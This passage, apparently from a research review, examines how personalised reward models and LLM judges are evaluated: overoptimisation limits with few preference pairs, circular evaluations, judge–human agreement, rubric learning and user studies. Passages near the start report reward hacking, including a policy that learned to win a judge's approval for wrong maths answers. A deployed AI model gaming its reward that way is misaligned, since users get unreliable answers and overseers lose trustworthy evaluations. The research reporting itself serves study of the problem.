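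The design of the reward model may limit reward hacking. In LoRe, Ana's choices set only a few weights on reward functions learned from all users. If none of those functions rewards lists, five unrepresentative pairs can't create one that does. The pairs can still produce the wrong weights for her, and the policy can still exploit errors in the shared functions.

General reward models do become easier to exploit with less data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies hardly beat chance, whatever their size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward from M comparisons:

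gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K the KL divergence the policy may use, and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise the limit. With p = 0.1 and 14 comparisons, that happens at K = 1.3, which is roughly best-of-9. With 300,000 comparisons it happens at K = 11.

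Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew roughly with √(log M), as predicted, though log M fit the results almost as well. The limit for Ana is only illustrative, because the theory treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated and doesn't cover what a personalised reward model learns from other users.

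Nobody seems to have measured how reward hacking changes with the number of pairs per user. The nearest attempt is PreferenceHack, a benchmark in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) that gives a reward model 80 examples and tests it on 920 pairs designed to expose common biases. But the examples don't come from individual users, and the benchmark scores ready-made pairs instead of optimising a policy against the reward model. A direct test would use a separate gold reward model for each simulated user, fit proxies to 5, 15, 50 and 100 of that user's choices, and find the N at which the gold reward starts to fall.

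### Partly circular evaluations

An evaluation can also be partly circular. *Personalized RewardBench* uses the same rubrics twice, first to build its test pairs and then to judge the answers from best-of-16 and PPO. This is much less serious than a model scoring its own output, because the reward models were never given the rubrics and so could not steer towards them. But it does complicate the comparison with older benchmarks, whose pairs come from other people's choices on other questions. Some of the new benchmark's higher correlations may reflect the shared rubrics.

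There is a good argument for using the same rubrics in the test and the final judgement. If a rubric correctly lists what the asker needs, giving the judge a different standard would only add error. The researchers also found that the judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of all 2,830 pairs and preferred the opposite answer in only nine.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the raters preferred the chosen answer in 2,827 of the 2,830 pairs. A judge that always picked the chosen answer would have agreed with them 99.9% of the time. Few doubtful pairs remained because the researchers had regenerated answers that annotators found unsatisfactory. The raters also used the same rubrics as the judge. Their agreement shows that the judge can tell an answer written to cover a rubric from one written to avoid it.

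On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gave the chosen answers an average of 0.86 and the rejected ones 0.39. The correlation depends on the best-of-16 answers, which are much harder to separate. Their averages for the six reward models all lay within 0.05 of each other, and nobody checked the judge against human judgments on these answers.

Tuning a setting on the reported score is an even milder problem. Rezk and colleagues partly did this with λ and ROUGE-1 on Pref-LaMP. If five settings are equally good and each average has an independent error of 0.3 points, the best of the five will look about 0.35 points better than it is. That is enough to produce a small false lead, but not enough to explain a win rate of 99.9%.

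### Breaking the loop

One solution is to train a second reward model as the judge. In a personalised system this divides already scarce data, since Ana's 14 pairs would have to be split into seven for steering and seven for judging. The judge also needs its own shared parameters, trained on choices from a different set of users, or it will inherit the first model's errors.

Even a separate judge can make the same mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model on its own answers to school maths problems, rewarding answers that a judge approved without seeing the answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Judges from two other model families also accepted a larger share of wrong answers, up from 48% to 57% for one and from 76% to 92% for the other. Rewarding correct answers instead did not inflate the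 judge's scores.

Adding more judges may not help much. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use tasks, the best judges tended to fail on the same cases, and a vote among three beat the best single judge by only about a point. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) had more success scoring written reports by combining a judge from a different model family with checks against source documents. For Ana's taste, the only sources to check against are what she has chosen, written or said.

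Testing on held-out users, as Rezk and colleagues did on PRISM and the Reddit summaries, guards against choosing settings that suit only the training users. However, it leaves less data for training, and the win rate is still circular if a new user's reward model both steers the text and scores it.

Comparing outputs with text the user wrote avoids the circularity of scoring them with their own reward model, because the user's text doesn't depend on any reward model. However, people have to answer the prompts themselves, and the score favours outputs that imitate their answers.

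## Judgements by people and by language models

Another way to evaluate a policy is to ask a judge whether its text suits the user. The judge can be the user, a stranger who has read about the user, or a language model with the same information in its prompt. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from a 2025 computational linguistics conference. Seventeen used LLM judges, and only two ran studies with their systems' intended users.

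Users, strangers and LLM judges have different information about how good a personalised response is. Suppose a policy explains mortgages to Ana. She knows whether she understood the explanation and whether it annoyed her, even if she could never have listed her tastes in advance, but she may miss a mistake about interest rates. A stranger who has read that Ana is a nurse and likes short answers can check the length but must guess whether the rest suits her, probably from personal taste. An LLM judge must also infer what suits Ana. It can process far more of her old messages than a stranger would read, but it may also favour the policy's tendencies, especially if the judge and the policy are the same model.

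### Strangers saw little benefit

Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested personalised responses using attributes of real people in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and had a language model list each person's lasting traits and preferences, such as being a Java developer. They paired these attributes with prompts from another dataset, and three annotators marked which ones should affect the answer. Five recent models each answered the prompts twice, once with the attributes that most annotators had marked and once without.

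The same annotators compared the two answers without knowing which was which. For each attribute, they gave a rating from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). Each annotator gave 367 ratings across 80 pairs of answers.

The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones, including cases where they had no preference. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation (3 is neutral). Responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged just above 3, while those from two smaller open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, averaged below it.

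People had already removed the irrelevant attributes, which made the test easier in one respect. When the models filtered the attributes themselves, they marked 40% to 60% as relevant, while each annotator marked about 20%. One small model treated a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about music theory.

However, the annotators were not the people whose attributes they read, and those people had neither asked the questions nor seen the answers. The 54.6% is therefore how often strangers saw no advantage in using an attribute. Ana might disagree with a stranger about whether a reference to nursing improves an answer.

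### LLM judges gave higher ratings

Zhang and colleagues also had the five models rate the responses.

| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with the annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Every model rated personalisation more favourably than the annotators did. Llama's ratings correlated most strongly with the annotators' but were also the most inflated. Such a judge could be somewhat useful for comparing two personalised systems, but it would greatly exaggerate the benefit of personalising at all.

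The researchers also trained small reward models on the annotators' ratings, and these reached a correlation of only about 0.3. They had few ratings to learn from, and a reward model trained on more would probably do better.

The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.325 on average, so it may look as if the best judge, at 0.38, did better than a person. But the comparison is unfair, because the judge's figure is a correlation with the average of three people, which is less noisy than one person's ratings. If r is the typical correlation between two annotators, a fourth annotator of the same kind should correlate with the average of the other three at about

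r / √((1 + 2r) / 3),

which is 0.44 for r = 0.325. By the same reasoning, the noise ceiling for a perfect predictor of the group's opinion is about 0.77. The best LLM judge was therefore somewhat worse than one more stranger would have been, and far from the ceiling.

Some of the judges' errors came from rewarding visible personalisation. A response can begin "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continue exactly as the generic one would. The annotators' ratings of responses that openly mentioned an attribute differed by only 0.03 points from their ratings of those that did not. Several of the open models rated responses that openly mentioned an attribute higher, while Claude rated them 0.39 points lower.

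The models that mentioned attributes most often in their own answers also tended to reward mentions most as judges. The rank correlation was 0.90, so the two rankings of the five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours. A random order would agree at least that well about 4% of the time, so the pattern needs checking with more models. If it holds, a developer who uses one model as both policy and judge will get inflated scores, even without training the policy on the judge's ratings. Only language models rated P-GenRM's policies, so the pattern is also a reason to treat those ratings with caution.

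### Agreement depends on the task

Other studies report much better agreement between LLM judges and people. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how well the output of CARD and other systems suited each user on a scale of 1 to 5, and compared its scores with human ratings. The Pearson correlation was 0.73 for paper titles, 0.68 for news headlines and 0.66 for tweets, an average of 0.69. The average rank correlation, which is the fairer comparison with the table above, was 0.67.

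The difference in task probably explains much of this gap. The prompt for Song and colleagues' judge included the user's own text as an example of a response worth 5, so the judge could give high scores to whatever resembled that text. Zhang and colleagues' judges had no such example and had to decide whether an attribute made an answer more useful.

The outputs in the CARD study also differed more in quality. CARD's average score from the judge was about twice the unpersonalised policy's on titles and tweets. Larger differences in quality raise the correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings, even if the judge is no more precise. Suppose a judge's score and a person's rating each equal the true quality plus an independent error with a variance of 1. The same judge's scores would then have a correlation with the person's ratings of 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67 if the true quality had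 a variance of 2, and 0.6/(0.6 + 1) = 0.38 if it had a variance of 0.6.

Scoring output against the user's own text can miss improvements on that text. People rated CARD's paper titles 10.5% higher than the authors' own, but the judge was told to treat the author's title as worth the top score, so it could not have rated CARD's titles higher.

Agreement between people and LLM judges varies over a similar range when they compare two responses. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge agreed in 90% of cases with the majority vote of human annotators who had read the same user profile. The responses came from models before and after fine-tuning, so many of the differences may have been obvious. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators guessed which of two systems a described user would find more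 satisfying. They agreed with the LLM judges in 59% of ratings and with each other in only 47%. The annotators called 22% of comparisons a tie, which the judges rarely did. When two judges agreed and the annotator did not choose a tie, the annotator agreed with them 83% of the time.

Judges do better when the question is specific. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for defined faults, such as bringing in irrelevant personal details or flattering the user's views. An LLM judge agreed with each of six annotators on 71% to 97% of the cases, though each fault had only 34 cases.

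The choice of people matters as much as the question they are asked. Narayanan correlated a language-model judge's ratings of ordinary summaries with those of experts and crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, depending on which quality was rated, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Increasing the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the average correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but left the correlation with crowdworkers close to zero. A more capable judge could likewise get better at predicting what annotators think Ana wants without getting better at predicting what she wants.

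### Predicting users' own answers

A stricter test compares the judge with the users themselves. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave GPT-4 a description of a person and asked which of two answers that person had preferred or given. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time on PRISM, 64% on OpinionQA (a collection of survey answers) and 59% on people's reactions to distressing news articles. Guessing would average 50%.

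Even the 73% is little evidence of personalisation. GPT-4 was still right about 73% of the time when the PRISM profiles included only the person's religion. Its accuracy must have come mostly from picking the answer that nearly anyone would prefer, which a global reward model can also do. On OpinionQA, the same change lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%, so the fuller profile helped a little.

Dong and colleagues recommend asking the judge how certain it is and relying on the judgements it reports as highly certain. On PRISM this raised GPT-4's accuracy to about 90%, but only 12% of the pairs qualified. When the judge was given only the user's religion, accuracy on the high-certainty pairs was still 88%. The filter seems to select pairs in which one response is plainly better, and these are the least useful for testing personalisation.

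On 300 OpinionQA questions, GPT-4 predicted a person's real answer about as well as strangers did. It was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the majority vote of three crowdworkers. GPT-4 was right in 38 of the 48 cases where it was most certain, and the crowdworkers in 30 of the 42 where they were, but these are too few cases to establish a difference. An LLM judge can therefore be as good as a human annotator and still be a poor substitute for the user. Agreement between the judge and the annotator can't reveal this, since both work from the same incomplete description of the user.

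Balepur and colleagues found a similar problem with models newer than GPT-4. They built MyScholarQA, which infers a researcher's interests from a few papers, suggests ways to tailor a literature report, and then writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer science researchers examined output made for them and said what they liked and disliked. Balepur and colleagues then gave four LLM judges the same material, with definitions and examples of each kind of fault, and asked them to predict whether the user had been satisfied.

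For every output the user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always predicting "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better than that, though a judge's predictions could contain some information about users' opinions without beating this baseline. Better prompts or training might improve the judges' accuracy, but varying the number of examples made little difference.

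Many of the faults would be hard for an outsider to see. Profiles sometimes used terms from the wrong research field or presented something true of one paper as true of all the user's work. Suggestions could be so specific that they would leave out material the user wanted.

An earlier trial provides another reason for caution about simulated users. LLM judges given a simulated researcher's profile chose personalised suggestions over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, whereas five real researchers liked about 60% of each kind. Five people are too few to be conclusive, but the judges may have just been recognising which suggestions matched the profile.

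### Rubrics learned from a user's history

Qiu and colleagues try to personalise LLM judges with a method called PARL, in which a language model reads some of a user's past texts and writes a rubric for judging new ones. Ana's rubric might include "makes its point in one sentence" and "avoids exclamation marks". The system checks each criterion against the texts it came from and drops any that those texts don't consistently meet.

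It then trains the rubric writer by reinforcement learning. A text's score S is the average probability, according to an LLM judge, that it meets each criterion. The reward is high when another text by the user, y, outscores several machine imitations y′:

Γ = Π σ(κ · (S(y) − S(y′))),

where the product runs over the imitations and κ sets how sharply the reward responds to a difference. With κ = 10, leads of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 over three imitations give 0.95 × 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the lead over the last imitation were also 0.3, the product would be 0.66. A rubric that lets even one imitation match the user therefore earns much less. One version, PARL-B, uses this product, while PARL-A also multiplies it by the score of the user's text. Both adjust for the number of criteria.

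In the final test, a text passes only if it meets every criterion in the user's rubric. The table shows the pass rate of users' own texts minus that of the most successful imitation method, in percentage points.

| Rubric writer | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 8B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Untrained, 235B | +0.7 | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| Trained only to favour the user's text | 0.0 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
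| PARL-A | +2.6 | +7.8 | +1.8 |
| PARL-B | +0.3 | +3.6 | +5.4 |

The untrained models' rubrics failed to rank the user's own text first in three of six cases and barely did so in the others. On two of the tasks, training without the imitations produced criteria so lenient that almost every text passed. Qiu and colleagues also tried a plain LLM judge, which read the user's history and gave each text a score from 1 to 5. It did reasonably well on Amazon reviews, but it scored some machine-written Reddit posts above the user's own and hardly distinguished between headlines.

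PARL scored users' own texts above the best imitations on all three tasks, but only by 0.3 to 7.8 points. It was much better at separating users' texts from unpersonalised ones. With PARL-A, 93% of users' own Amazon reviews passed, compared with 91% of the best imitations and 27% of the unpersonalised reviews. The small margin over the imitations could mean that the rubrics miss what is distinctive about a user, or that the imitations are very good, since even a perfect rubric would show no margin over a perfect imitation.

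The test also measures whether a rubric identifies the author's own writing rather than what the author would like. If a policy wrote a review that Ana preferred to her own, a rubric that also scored it higher would fail the test. The human ratings of CARD's titles suggest that such cases occur.

The comparison also shares a weakness with CARD's training pairs, because only the user's text was written by a person. Testing Ana's rubric on Ben's texts would show how much of it is specific to her. Even then, someone would have to ask Ana to rank new responses and check whether the rubric gives the same ranking.

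### When users judge for themselves

Shenfeld and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with PReF, their personalised reward model. They asked 28 volunteers to choose between two responses 30 times each. PReF learned each person's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer, who didn't know that anything had changed. The volunteers chose the adapted response 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%.

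This is some of the best evidence that a personalised reward model can improve text by the user's own standard. The gain was smaller than when a language model simulated the users and picked PReF's responses 83% of the time after 10 choices and 85% after 20. Each simulated user had only two fixed preferences, such as liking short answers.

The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation, because some of PReF's changes might have appealed to everybody. Showing volunteers responses adapted to somebody else would have tested this. The experiment also used a single reward model with different weights for each person, so it can't show whether a model with higher ranking accuracy would have won more often.

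The researchers interviewed about MyScholarQA were satisfied with 73% of what they rated, but they had no unpersonalised output for comparison. In the earlier trial, all five participants preferred their personalised report to a generic one. The interviews also showed that users can misjudge output. The system highlighted the passages it had tailored, and when it failed to highlight one, some users assumed the content was missing.

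*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found that personalisation had little effect on how people saw the chatbot. In the experiment, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot used summaries of participants' earlier conversations for one group, their answers to a long survey for another, and no personal information for a third. People's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed more through repeated use than through personalisation. Personalisation did affect some attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information.

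The researchers planned the trial around 0.3 standard deviations as the smallest difference of interest. With a difference of that size, a random person from a personalised group would give a higher rating than a random person from the unpersonalised group about 58% of the time. The trial could have missed a smaller benefit. Unlike in the PReF experiment, nobody saw two versions of the same response. Ana may prefer the adapted answer when she sees both, but be equally satisfied with either one alone, as she would normally see it.

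The method of personalisation may matter too. Akbulut and colleagues put personal information in the prompt. They describe another 2026 study, by Kirk and colleagues, in which users preferred models fine-tuned on preference data to both unpersonalised models and models with user information in the prompt. Rezk and colleagues' results for larger policies pointed the other way, but they measured resemblance to authors' own titles, while Kirk and colleagues' users judged responses written for them to read.
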